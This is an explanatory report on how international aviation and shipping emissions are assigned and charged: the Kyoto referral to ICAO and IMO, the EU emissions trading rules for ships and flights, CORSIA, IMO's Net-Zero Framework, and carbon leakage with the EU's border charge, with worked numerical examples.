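A large allocation need not be a burden if it is also counted in the base year. The Netherlands had agreed to cut its domestic emissions by about 10 million tonnes by 2008–2012. If 33 million tonnes of shipping fuel were added to both its 1990 figure and its later ones, the effect on its target would depend on whether sales had grown. Growing sales at the port would have made the target harder to reach. According to Transport & Environment, countries with big ports and airports feared such growth because bunker emissions were rising.

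### The referral to ICAO and IMO

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did not settle how to attribute emissions from international flights and shipping to countries. Under Article 2.2, industrialised countries must pursue limits on these emissions by "working through" two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), but the article sets no figure or date. The countries' binding targets covered domestic flights and shipping but not international ones, and SBSTA was to keep working on how to include the international emissions.

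The EU wanted to settle the question before 2005, in time for negotiations on the next round of targets. Denmark surveyed the member states in 2002, during its EU presidency, and six of them and the European Commission had replied when the Danish Environmental Protection Agency published the results. Only three of the seven ranked the options. The Commission preferred fuel sales for aviation and the ship's route for shipping. Austria wanted to assign emissions to companies rather than to countries. Spain put the nationality of the airline first, then fuel sales, the route of the aircraft and the route of passengers. This ranking almost exactly follows the emissions each rule gives Spain in van Velzen and Wit's study, from smallest to largest. The replies were provisional and Spain may have had other reasons, but a delegation could easily see from such a table which rule favoured its country.

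Faber and colleagues blame the deadlock partly on the division of work. SBSTA discussed which country should answer for the emissions, while ICAO and IMO discussed what to do about them. Governments were unlikely to accept responsibility for emissions they had no agreed way to control. Another difficulty was that only industrialised countries had Kyoto targets. Measures that applied only to their airlines and shipowners could cause carbon leakage, as competitors from other countries took over their business. Many developing countries replied that measures on their own companies would contradict the climate treaties, which gave rich countries the duty to act first. ICAO and IMO had always treated all states alike, so each side could appeal to an established principle.

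In a 2009 history, the campaign group Transport & Environment complained that neither agency had agreed a binding measure on these emissions in nearly twelve years. IMO adopted a binding efficiency standard for new ships in 2011. It limits the emissions of a ship's design per unit of transport work, but not total emissions.

SBSTA kept the subject on its agenda. UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA* lists the outcome of each session since 1995. In 1999 the committee found the industrialised countries' data often incomplete and inconsistent. Expert meetings on methods followed in 2003 and 2004. In May 2005 the members could not agree on substantial conclusions, and they postponed the matter at every session until the end of 2007. From 2008 to 2017 they mostly noted what ICAO and IMO had reported and invited them to report again. They could not agree even on such conclusions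 in 2018 and 2019, or at either session in 2023. At each session in 2024 and 2025 they agreed to continue at the next one. The November 2025 session, in Belém, passed the item on to June 2026. UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* lists new submissions from ICAO and IMO for that session.

The Paris Agreement does not mention aviation or shipping. Its reporting rules, adopted in 2018, still keep bunker emissions out of national totals, but a government may include them in its own target. Britain, for example, announced in 2021 that its carbon budget for 2033–2037 would cover its share of international aviation and shipping.

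### Half of every voyage to Europe

In January 2024 the EU extended its emissions trading system, in which companies must hand in a permit for each tonne they emit, to cargo and passenger ships of 5,000 gross tonnage or more. Shipping companies need permits for all the emissions from a voyage between two EU ports, and for half of those from a voyage between an EU port and a port outside the EU, in either direction. This is the shared version of the route option from 1996, except that the EU claims only its own half and nobody has to claim the other. The requirement was phased in, covering 40% of these emissions for 2024, 70% for 2025 and all of them from 2026.

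The obligation applies whatever the ship's flag, and falls on the owner or on a manager or charterer who has taken over responsibility for running the ship. The EU does not divide the tonnes among national inventories. Each company answers to the authorities of one member state. For a company not registered in the EU, this is usually the state where its ships have called most often.

Suppose a container ship burns 2,000 tonnes of fuel sailing from Singapore to Rotterdam, releasing 6,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company needs permits for half of that, or 3,150 tonnes. If the ship stopped at Tanger Med, in Morocco, and the stop counted as the start of a new voyage, only emissions from the leg between Morocco and Rotterdam would count. If the ship burned a sixth of its fuel on that leg, the company would need permits for about 525 tonnes.

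The EU's 2023 directive therefore ignores container ships' stops at certain nearby ports. A port qualifies if it is less than 300 nautical miles from an EU port and transhipment, the transfer of containers from one ship to another, makes up more than 65% of its container traffic. The Commission's first list, from October 2023, named Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt. The ship in the example would still need permits for 3,150 tonnes, because the rule treats its voyage as running from Singapore to Rotterdam.

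The rule, however, applies to ships rather than containers. If the large ship unloads everything at Tanger Med and turns back, it has made no voyage to the EU and needs no permits. A smaller ship can then carry the containers on to Europe, and the trading system covers only that ship's journeys. Unloading takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if the saving on permits is large enough. A higher carbon price would make unloading more attractive, both at Tanger Med and at distant ports that the list does not cover.

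### A charge on the ship

IMO's own proposal, the Net-Zero Framework, would charge ships instead of assigning their emissions to countries. It would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage on international voyages, whatever their flag. The charge would depend on how much greenhouse gas a ship's fuel causes per unit of energy, including emissions from producing the fuel. Each year has two targets, set relative to the 2008 average of 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. In 2028 the looser target would be 4% below that average and the stricter one 17% below.

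A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel in 2028, with emissions per unit of energy exactly at the 2008 average, uses about 402 million megajoules and emits about 37,500 tonnes. About 1,500 of those tonnes would be over the looser target, and the owner would pay $380 for each, or $570,000. The owner would also pay $100 for each of the 4,900 tonnes between the two targets. The total would be about $1.06 million, or $28 per tonne emitted. A ship that beats the stricter target would earn credits, which its owner could sell. The money from the charges would go into an IMO fund that pays for cleaner fuels and help to developing countries, among other things.

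Since no country's total changes, governments have no attribution rule to negotiate. Re-registering a ship in another country would not help its owner much. Flag states would check the records and issue the certificates, but the countries where ships call can inspect them, and under IMO's pollution convention they must not treat ships from non-member states more favourably than others. The framework does not limit the total fuel that the world's ships may burn, so a growing fleet could meet the targets while its emissions fell more slowly than the percentages suggest.

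IMO's environment committee approved the text in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States had left the talks, and before the adoption meeting in October it threatened countries that supported the framework with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. On 17 October 2025 delegates voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the meeting for a year, which left the framework approved but not binding and delayed the adoption vote until at least October 2026. The pollution convention requires at least sixteen months between adoption and entry into force, so even if delegates adopt the framework in late 2026, the first charges would come no sooner than 2028.

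Flags of convenience still have some influence over the result. Two-thirds of the convention's voting members must approve the amendments, which then fail if a third of the members object, or if members with half of the world's shipping tonnage do. A ship's tonnage counts toward the country whose flag it flies.

The delay could also change the EU's half-voyage rule. If the IMO has no global pricing measure by 2028, the 2023 directive requires the Commission to examine whether the EU should charge for more than 50% of the emissions on voyages between EU and non-EU countries.

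## The EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for whole flights

The EU charges a ship for half of its voyage from Singapore to Rotterdam. Its first law on aircraft, passed in 2008, covered entire flights between Singapore and Amsterdam, regardless of who owned the airline. More than twenty governments objected, and the EU exempted long-haul flights before the first payment was due.

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has limited emissions from power stations and factories since 2005. Governments issue a fixed number of one-tonne permits, called allowances, and the number falls over time. They auction some and give others away. A company that hands in too few to cover its emissions for the year must pay a fine of at least €100 per missing tonne and still hand in the missing allowances. Companies can trade allowances, so if the price is €60, a power station that can cut a tonne for €30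 will do so and sell its spare allowance, perhaps to a cement works whose cheapest cut costs €90. The number of allowances limits total emissions, and the price influences who makes the cuts. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the sectors in the system have cut their emissions by more than half since 2005, though subsidies for renewable energy also contributed.

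### Every flight that touches an EU airport

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2008/101/EC* (2008) added aviation to the system from 1 January 2012. It counted emissions from every flight leaving an airport in a member state, and from every flight arriving at one from outside the EU. A flight from Paris to Rome counted once, at departure. A flight from San Francisco to the EU counted on arrival, and the return flight on departure.

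The EU capped aviation emissions for 2012 at 97% of the 2004–2006 average, which was about 219 million tonnes, and gave airlines 85% of that year's allowances free. Each airline reported to a single member state. For a European airline this was the country that had licensed it, and for a foreign one it was usually the country where its flights caused the most emissions. American Airlines, Continental and United had to report to Britain, then an EU member.

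An aircraft that burns 70 tonnes of kerosene between San Francisco and London releases about 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The American airlines that opposed the directive calculated where the emissions on this route occur.

| Where the aircraft is | Share of emissions | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| United States airspace | 29% | 64 |
| Canadian airspace | 37% | 81 |
| Over the high seas | 25% | 55 |
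| EU airspace | 9% | 20 |
| Whole flight | 100% | 220 |

The airline needed allowances for all 220 tonnes of CO2, although it had released 200 of them outside the EU. Allowances sold for less than €10 each at the end of 2011, so covering the whole flight would have cost under €2,200, or less than €9 for each of 250 passengers, even without free allowances. The airlines and their governments objected mainly to the EU's claim of authority over the 200 tonnes released outside its territory.

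### The American airlines' case

The three airlines and their trade association, the Air Transport Association of America, sued the British government in London in 2009. The High Court referred the questions of international law to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 21 December 2011 (*Judgment of the Court*, case C-366/10). The airlines argued that the directive regulated flights over other countries and the high seas, breached the Chicago Convention, and was a tax on fuel, which an air transport agreement between the EU and the United States prohibited.

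The Court did not test the directive against the Chicago Convention because it concluded that the convention did not bind the EU. Every member state had joined the convention, but the EU itself had not, and the members had not transferred all their powers in this field to the EU. This was a limited victory for the EU, because the convention still bound the member states that had to enforce the directive. The airlines also relied on the Kyoto Protocol's instruction to work through ICAO, but the Court found that provision too imprecise for a private company to invoke.

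The Court did accept that customary international law bound the EU, including the principles that each state has exclusive sovereignty over its airspace and that no state can claim sovereignty over the high seas. However, it held that the directive respected both principles because it applied only when an airline chose to use an EU airport, not when aircraft merely flew over other countries or the ocean. While the aircraft was at the airport, the member state had full jurisdiction over it and could make access to its market conditional on environmental rules. The Court added that the EU may regulate pollution that reaches its territory even if part of the cause lies elsewhere.

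On taxation, the Court said that a fuel tax requires a direct link between the quantity of fuel and the amount paid. Under the ETS, an airline's bill also depends on how many free allowances it has and on the market price of allowances. An airline with spare allowances could make a profit. This argument is convincing for the total bill but less so for each extra tonne of fuel, because burning another tonne of kerosene always uses up 3.15 allowances that the airline must buy or could otherwise have sold.

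The airlines also lost their discrimination claim, because the directive treated European and foreign carriers on the same route alike. The law firm Clifford Chance (2011) told clients in a briefing that the extension was valid and would take effect on 1 January.

### What landing at an airport justifies

The Court decided whether the EU may set this condition. Its reasons give much weaker support to the claim that the EU should count all 220 tonnes.

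Britain has power over the aircraft because it lands in London, but the United States has the same power because it takes off from San Francisco. If the United States had copied the directive, the airline would have needed allowances for 440 tonnes on a flight that released 220. A rule that every country can adopt without double counting would have to cover departures only, or half of each flight. The directive partly addressed this problem. If another country took its own measures on flights to Europe, the Commission could consider exempting those flights, and the EU would then charge only for departures to that country.

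The argument that the pollution reaches Europe has a different weakness. Carbon dioxide warms Europe equally whether an aircraft releases it over Canada or over Kent, but the same is true of carbon dioxide from a Canadian power station, which the EU does not charge. Harm to Europe cannot explain why the EU charges for the flight but not the power station, so the justification must rest on the landing. If landing were enough, the EU could also require an airline that uses Heathrow to buy allowances for its flights between San Francisco and Chicago.

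The better defence is that the emissions over Canada are part of the service the airline sells in London. The aircraft has to fly the distance in between to reach London, but it can get there without the Chicago flights. The EU therefore has a reasonable claim to some of the 220 tonnes, but the United States has an equally good one. The route options that the climate convention's secretariat considered in 1996 split a flight's emissions between its two ends for much the same reason.

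Counting flights by where they land also gave an advantage to airlines with hubs just outside Europe. Emissions from the whole trip would count if a traveller flew non-stop from Bangkok to Paris, but only those from the Dubai to Paris flight would count if the traveller changed planes in Dubai.

### The backlash of 2012

Opposition began before the Court ruled. In September 2011 officials from 26 countries met in Delhi and called on the EU to leave foreign airlines out, and ICAO's governing council endorsed their position in November.

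On 6 February 2012 China's aviation authority barred Chinese airlines from taking part in the system, or raising fares because of it, without government approval. On 22 February more than twenty countries, including China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, adopted a joint declaration in Moscow that listed possible countermeasures, such as bans like China's, extra charges on European airlines, a review of air traffic agreements and a formal complaint to ICAO under the Chicago Convention.

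In early March EADS, then the parent company of Airbus, said that China was withholding approval for its airlines' orders of 45 long-haul aircraft, worth about $12 billion. Airbus and several European airlines wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to warn them about lost orders and jobs.

Most foreign airlines nevertheless reported their 2011 emissions. In May the Commission announced that only eight Chinese and two Indian airlines had failed to do so, and that these ten accounted for less than 3% of the total. The American airlines had reported under protest. Control over airports was therefore enough to make nearly all airlines report, though none had yet had to hand in allowances. The threat to aircraft orders instead put pressure on European governments through an industry that had nothing to do with the charge.

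The Commission announced its retreat on 12 November 2012, three days after ICAO's council had agreed to set up a high-level group on a global measure. On 27 November, President Obama signed a law that allows the transport secretary to prohibit American airlines from taking part in the ETS, a power the secretary has never used. Congress had been working on the bill for more than a year, so the EU was expecting the law.

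### Stopping the clock

The Commission called its retreat "stop the clock" and said the exemption would give ICAO time to agree a global scheme. The exemption became law in April 2013, just before airlines had to hand in allowances for 2012. Airlines still needed allowances for flights within the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

In October 2013 the Commission proposed a compromise in which airlines would again pay for long-haul flights, but only for the part inside European airspace. For the San Francisco flight, that would have meant paying for 20 tonnes instead of 220. The proposal avoided the complaint about charging for emissions over other countries. But ICAO's members had just voted down a text that would have allowed regional schemes of this kind without other countries' consent, which suggests their main objection was to the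 EU acting alone. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the idea and in 2014 extended the exemption to the end of 2016.

They extended it again in 2017, to the end of 2023, and in 2023, to the end of 2026. The system now covers flights within the EEA and departures from it to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Realtid's *Nytt klimatbråk kan göra flygresan till Dubai dyrare*, a Swedish news report, cites Commission figures that these flights emitted 62.7 million tonnes in 2025. That is less than a third of the average of 219 million tonnes a year emitted in 2004–2006 by flights covered by the 2008 rule, although Britain's departure from the EU accounts for part of the drop.

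### CORSIA, the global scheme

ICAO's members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in October 2016. It lets airlines emit above a baseline, without limit, if they buy carbon credits for reductions made elsewhere. Two countries could then claim the same reduction.

An airline reports its fuel use on international flights to one state, usually the one that issued its operating certificate. That state checks the figures, sends totals to ICAO and makes the airline buy the required credits. So Emirates answers to the United Arab Emirates for a flight from Dubai to Paris, and Air France answers to France for the same route. This avoids the objection raised in 2012, because no foreign government charges the airline. Enforcement therefore depends on each government's willingness to act against its own airlines.

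An airline's home country enforces the scheme, but the airline needs credits only for flights between two participating countries. The same rule applies to every airline on a route, so competitors are treated alike. Realtid reports that 130 countries are participating in 2026. But China and India had not joined the voluntary phases, and Euronews (2026) reports an industry campaign group's estimate that the scheme covers about 60% of carbon dioxide from international flights.

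The scheme has three phases. States could volunteer for the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, and for the first phase, from 2024 to 2026. The second phase, from 2027 to 2035, is compulsory for countries with a significant share of world air traffic. According to Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms*, flights to and from the least developed countries and small island states remain exempt.

The baseline was originally the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. When the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, including that year would have lowered the baseline and raised airlines' costs, so ICAO used 2019 alone for the pilot phase. Since 2024 the baseline has been 85% of 2019 emissions. An airline's obligation until 2032 is

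credits = airline's emissions on covered routes × (sector's emissions − baseline) ÷ sector's emissions

Suppose covered routes produced 400 million tonnes in 2019, so that the baseline is 340 million. If they produce 400 million again, they exceed the baseline by 60 million tonnes, or 15% of the total, so every airline has to offset 15% of its emissions. An airline that emits 2 million tonnes needs 300,000 credits, even if it emitted 3 million tonnes in 2019. From 2033, the airline's own growth counts for 15% of the formula.

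Airlines needed no credits for the pilot phase, because emissions stayed below the 2019 level in all three years. They need credits for 2024 to 2026, but have until 31 January 2028 to use them. Some have bought credits in advance, but no airline had to use any in the scheme's first six years.

The Commission's 2026 proposal cites ICAO's finding that international aviation emissions will keep growing above the baseline because participation is partial. The proposal puts that baseline at about 500 million tonnes a year.

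### The 2026 review

When the EU renewed the exemption in 2023, it required the Commission to assess CORSIA by 1 July 2026. Euronews reports that the ETS would probably expand to all flights leaving the EEA from January 2027 if CORSIA was not aligned with the Paris Agreement or covered less than 70% of global aviation emissions. CORSIA would miss the 70% threshold if the Commission measured coverage in the same way as the 60% estimate.

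The Commission published its proposal on 17 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe*, the Commission found that ICAO had not "yet" strengthened CORSIA enough, but it did not propose to cover all departures. Nothing would change in 2027 or 2028. From 2029 to 2032, airlines would need allowances for flights from the EEA to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. This area includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan. Private business jets would need allowances for all flights to and from the EEA.

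| Rule | Paris–Dubai | Dubai–Paris | Paris–New York | New York–Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 directive as written | Whole flight | Whole flight | Whole flight | Whole flight |
| 2013 airspace proposal | European part | European part | European part | European part |
| Rule in force since 2012 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2026 proposal, from 2029 | Whole flight | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

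Charging only for departures removes the double counting in the 2008 rule, since the destination country could charge for the return flight. The distance limit is harder to defend on environmental grounds. It is measured from Frankfurt rather than the departure airport, so a flight of about 6,100 kilometres from Lisbon to Dubai would be covered, while one of about 4,200 kilometres from Dublin to Halifax, Canada, would not.

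The choice of distance was political. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the Commission first planned to cover all departures, but its own transport, industry and trade departments resisted because they feared for European airlines and expected trade retaliation. In *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, Transport & Environment accepts the limit as a pragmatic first step, partly because it avoids American and Chinese airports, but calls for all departures to be covered from 2028. The group estimates that 47% of European aviation's emissions would still escape the charge under the limit. S&P Global quotes Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, defending the extension on grounds of competition: "quite a few countries subsidize their airlines in ways we do not".

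Airlines could deduct their CORSIA costs from what they owe under the ETS. Suppose a flight from Paris to Dubai emits 200 tonnes, an allowance costs €70, a CORSIA credit costs €20 and airlines have to offset 15% of their emissions. The airline owes €14,000 in allowances before the deduction and spends €600 on 30 credits. The deduction reduces the allowances it hands in from 200 to about 191, so its total cost remains €14,000. At these invented prices, the ETS costs more than twenty times as much as CORSIA alone, which helps explain why the deduction did not satisfy the airlines.

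The Commission also proposes to charge for these emissions without yet counting them as the EU's own. The EU's pledge under the Paris Agreement includes only the aviation emissions that the ETS covers until the end of 2026, and the proposal would leave the additional flights out of both that pledge and the EU's climate law.

### How other states responded

ICAO (2026) criticised the proposal on the day it appeared, saying it would undermine and duplicate the only global measure. IATA, the airlines' international association, and Airlines for America, the successor to the association that sued in 2009, also opposed the proposal.

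At ICAO's air transport conference in Montréal in November, Saudi Arabia, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, called for CORSIA to be the only scheme for international flights, according to Reuters' *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*. Qatar asked ICAO to study how the EU's plan would affect CORSIA, and several European countries disagreed with both. Corry (2026), in *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan*, adds that Türkiye warned of higher costs for its airlines. All five countries have major airports inside the 5,000-kilometre circle. So far they have opposed the plan through statements and requests at ICAO, without the bans or threats to aircraft orders seen in 2012.

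The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal and aim to agree by the end of March 2027. The current exemption for long-haul flights expires three months earlier, on 31 December 2026. In 2017, lawmakers renewed the exemption nearly a year after it had lapsed and backdated the renewal. They have time to do so again, since airlines do not have to hand in allowances for 2027 until September 2028.

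## Carbon leakage and the EU's charge on imported goods

European steel mills pay the EU's carbon price and compete with foreign mills that pay less for their emissions or nothing at all. If the price moves production to those competitors, some of the emissions saved in Europe occur elsewhere instead. To prevent this carbon leakage, the EU began applying a charge to imports of steel, cement and several other goods in 2026.

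The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. Suppose a country introduces a carbon price and its emissions fall from 100 million tonnes to 90 million, while emissions in the rest of the world rise by 1.4 million. The leakage rate is 14%, and global emissions fall by 8.6 million tonnes instead of 10 million. Economists measure both changes against what emissions would have been without the carbon price, which they can only estimate.

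The leakage rate can exceed 100%. If a climate policy closes a mill that emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and its customers buy the same amount from a mill that emits 2.4 tonnes, the rate is 120% and world emissions rise.

### How emissions leak

Leakage through lost market share can happen within months. A European mill raises its prices to cover the cost of its allowances, and some customers switch to a foreign mill with spare capacity.

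Leakage through investment takes years. A company may keep its European furnace running until it wears out and then build the next one in a country without a carbon price, so the leakage may not appear in output figures until the old furnace shuts down.

Cheaper fossil fuel can cause leakage even if no factory loses customers. When a large economy burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. The same market response leads other producers to replace part of the oil that Norway leaves in the ground.

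Emissions embodied in trade are leakage only if climate policy caused them. A country that has never had a steel industry, for example, imports all the emissions in its steel, but not because of its climate policy. Britain's imported emissions rose after 1996 partly because China became a cheap manufacturer, which would have happened without a carbon price. Leakage through fuel prices, meanwhile, may not show up in any country's imports, because the extra oil may be burned in local cars. A consumption-based account therefore can't measure leakage on its own.

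### What the models predict

Most predictions come from computable general equilibrium models, which represent whole economies and calculate the prices at which supply matches demand in every market. Others come from partial equilibrium models, which cover one or a few industries in more detail.

*Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Without a charge on imports, leakage rates were typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. When the models included a charge, the rates were typically between −5% and 15%, with a mean of 6%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell abroad.

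The 25 studies are not fully independent. According to the working-paper version, Branger and Quirion (2013), 14 of them came from one journal special issue, and nearly all the general equilibrium models used the same trade database.

Branger and Quirion also estimated how the assumptions affect the results. If Europe alone cut its emissions by 20%, their equation predicts a leakage rate of 17%, with a 95% range of 7% to 27%. If most other industrialised countries and China joined in, the rate would be 10%, since fewer places would remain without a carbon price. The Armington elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product, and assuming a high value instead of a low one adds about 3.4 percentage points to the predicted rate. Even after Branger and Quirion removed outliers, their equation explained only about half of the variation between estimates.

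In most general equilibrium models, some leakage remains after the import charge. Branger and Quirion think this is probably because a charge on steel does not affect the fuel-price channel, which most of the single-industry models leave out.

### What happened after carbon prices began

In *International trade and carbon leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) reported evidence of leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries only. Yet Branger and Quirion wrote in 2013 that statistical studies of actual policies had found no such evidence.

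In the 2010 version of their work, Aichele and Felbermayr calculated the carbon content of trade between 38 countries in 12 sectors from 1995 to 2005. They couldn't just compare countries with and without Kyoto targets, because a government that expected its emissions to fall anyway had less reason to refuse a target. They therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries took on targets. Members of the court were more likely to accept Kyoto targets, and joining it should not itself affect a country's emissions.

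Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto cut domestic emissions in the committed countries by 7% but did not lower their carbon footprints, and that the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by 17 percentage points. Their later journal article, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, reports that the carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from uncommitted ones rose by about 8%, and emissions per unit of those imports rose by about 3%. Metal products and paper were among the sectors most affected.

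The leakage rate is the increase in imported emissions as a share of the domestic cut, so an 8% rise in imported emissions can mean a different leakage rate. If a country cut 35 million tonnes at home and had been importing 100 million tonnes from uncommitted countries, an 8% rise would be 8 million tonnes, or 23% of the cut. The footprint result suggests a much higher rate, far above the models' usual range, since a 7% domestic cut with an unchanged footprint means that extra net imports replaced most of the saving. China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 is one reason for caution, because the comparison removes growth in Chinese exports that affected all buyers equally, but not growth that was larger in Europe for reasons unrelated to Kyoto.

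Studies of individual companies in the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) have mostly found no leakage. In a 2022 study, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues examined 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which had operations covered by the system. Multinationals should find it easiest to move production because they already have sites elsewhere, but between 2007 and 2014 the covered companies did not shift emissions out of Europe relative to the others. In a 2025 study, Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside the system with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable loss of output and no sign of outsourcing.

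*Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025) cites newer research that does find some leakage. Wang and Kuusi (2024) concluded that the ETS had moderately increased the carbon content of EU imports. Saussay and Sato (2024) found that energy prices influence where companies invest, although the effect was absent in most cases and strongest in energy-intensive industries. The OECD estimated that leakage through trade offsets about 13% of domestic emissions cuts, which is close to the models' average even though it excludes leakage through fuel prices.

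Models and after-the-fact studies differ partly because they examine different policies. Modellers usually assume a substantial carbon price that companies pay in full, but EU allowances cost less than €10 at the end of 2011, and heavy industry received most of its allowances free. A company that closed its plant could lose its free allowances, which gave it a reason to stay.

The statistical methods also miss some leakage. A study that compares regulated firms with unregulated ones can't detect leakage through fuel prices, because cheaper coal and oil affect both groups. Investment decisions made in 2014 may not show up in a company's emissions until the 2020s. The company studies that found little leakage are therefore good evidence about the effects of low carbon prices with free allowances, but weak evidence about what would happen at €80 a tonne without free allowances.

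### Charging for imported emissions

The EU is phasing out free allowances for the most exposed industries and replacing them with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The European Commission lists the covered sectors as cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers declare the emissions released in making their goods, called embedded emissions, and hand in one certificate per tonne of emissions. The certificate price follows the auction price of EU allowances.

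Foreign producers calculate emissions for each installation and divide them among its products. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), accredited verifiers must normally visit the site in the first year and at least every two years after that.

The charge on imported electricity is normally based on default emission values, and importers of other goods can choose default values instead of actual emissions. According to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026), the default value for these other goods is the exporting country's average emission intensity plus a mark-up. If the Commission lacks reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten highest-emitting exporters.

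Importers can report a mill's actual emissions or use a default value, so the dirtiest mills have the most reason to use the default. Suppose a country's average is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the mark-up is 10%, which makes the default 2.2 tonnes. A mill that emits 1.6 tonnes will report its actual emissions, while one that emits 2.6 will use the default. If each mill exports one tonne of steel, the imports are charged for 3.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 4.2. A larger mark-up makes the default less attractive, and the EU plans to raise the mark-ups over time.

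An importer can also deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid, but only the amount actually paid after free allowances and refunds. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that the Commission recognises mandatory carbon pricing schemes in countries including China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

An import of 1,000 tonnes of steel, at 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, has embedded emissions of 2,000 tonnes. If the EU carbon price is €80 a tonne and the producer has paid €20 a tonne at home, the charge is 2,000 × (€80 − €20), or €120,000. The €40,000 paid abroad reduces the number of certificates the importer owes from 2,000 to 1,500.

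European mills still receive some free allowances, so charging importers for every tonne would favour European producers. The EU therefore reduces the importer's obligation to reflect the free allocation. Under the schedule adopted in 2023, free allowances for these goods will be 2.5% below the full allocation in 2026 and 48.5% below it in 2030, and will end in 2034. The table is based on constant prices and a full allocation of 1.3 free allowances per tonne of steel for a European mill.

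| Year | Free allocation (tonnes) | Certificates needed | Charge on the importer | Cost to an EU mill with the same emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,267.5 | 232.5 | €18,600 | €58,600 |
| 2030 | 669.5 | 830.5 | €66,440 | €106,440 |
| 2034 | 0 | 1,500 | €120,000 | €160,000 |

In every row, the European mill pays the EU €40,000 more than the importer does, which is the amount the foreign producer has already paid at home. The total carbon cost is therefore the same for domestic and imported goods, which is the purpose of the mechanism.

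CBAM charges imports but gives European exporters no refund, so their steel still competes abroad with steel that carries no carbon cost. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, refunds for exporters reduced leakage by a further 4 percentage points, and extending the charge to all sectors reduced it by almost 11 points.

### The first year in force

From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. According to Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers must hand in their certificates for 2026 by 30 September 2027. The penalty for a missing certificate is €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation.

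CBAM certificate prices for 2026 come out quarterly. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) gives the first three as €75.36, €75.28 and €82.32. Shanghai Metals Market's *Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase* (2026) estimates that, at default values, an importer would pay a CBAM charge of about €157 per tonne of unwrought Chinese aluminium in the third quarter, equal to about 1.9 certificates.

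Between 2023 and 2025, the EU imported 156 million tonnes of goods covered by the charge, 69% of it iron and steel, according to Commission data cited in Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report. Ukraine supplied the most, at 21 million tonnes, followed by Türkiye and Russia. China was fifth, with 13 million.

The EU simplified the rules before the charge took effect. Since October 2025, companies importing less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year have been exempt, except for electricity and hydrogen. The Commission expects this to exempt about 90% of importers while keeping at least 99% of the emissions in the scheme. An importer that passes the threshold must pay the charge on all its covered imports for that year.

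Another change would extend the charge to goods further down the supply chain. European makers of metal furniture pay more for steel because of the carbon price, while imported metal furniture can enter the EU without a charge. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding about 180 types of product, mostly goods that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, including metal furniture. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) reports that the member states want about 200, along with rules against resource shuffling, in which a producer sends its cleanest output to the EU without cutting its total emissions. The European Parliament adopted its position in September 2026, and the three institutions scheduled their first political negotiation for 20 October.

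Norway and Iceland will also apply the charge from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*.

### Objections from exporting countries

Brazil, South Africa, India and China objected to carbon border charges in a joint statement in April 2021, three months before the Commission published its proposal. They called such charges discriminatory and contrary to the climate convention's principle that richer countries should do more. Russia opened a dispute over the EU's charge at the WTO in May 2025.

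The EU replies that its own mills pay the same carbon price and that it deducts any carbon price foreign producers have already paid. This answers the charge of discrimination well, because both mills in the example above bear the same cost. But it does not address the objection about fairness between rich and poor countries. The convention allows India to cut emissions more slowly than Germany, and a common carbon price on exports to Europe does not account for that difference.

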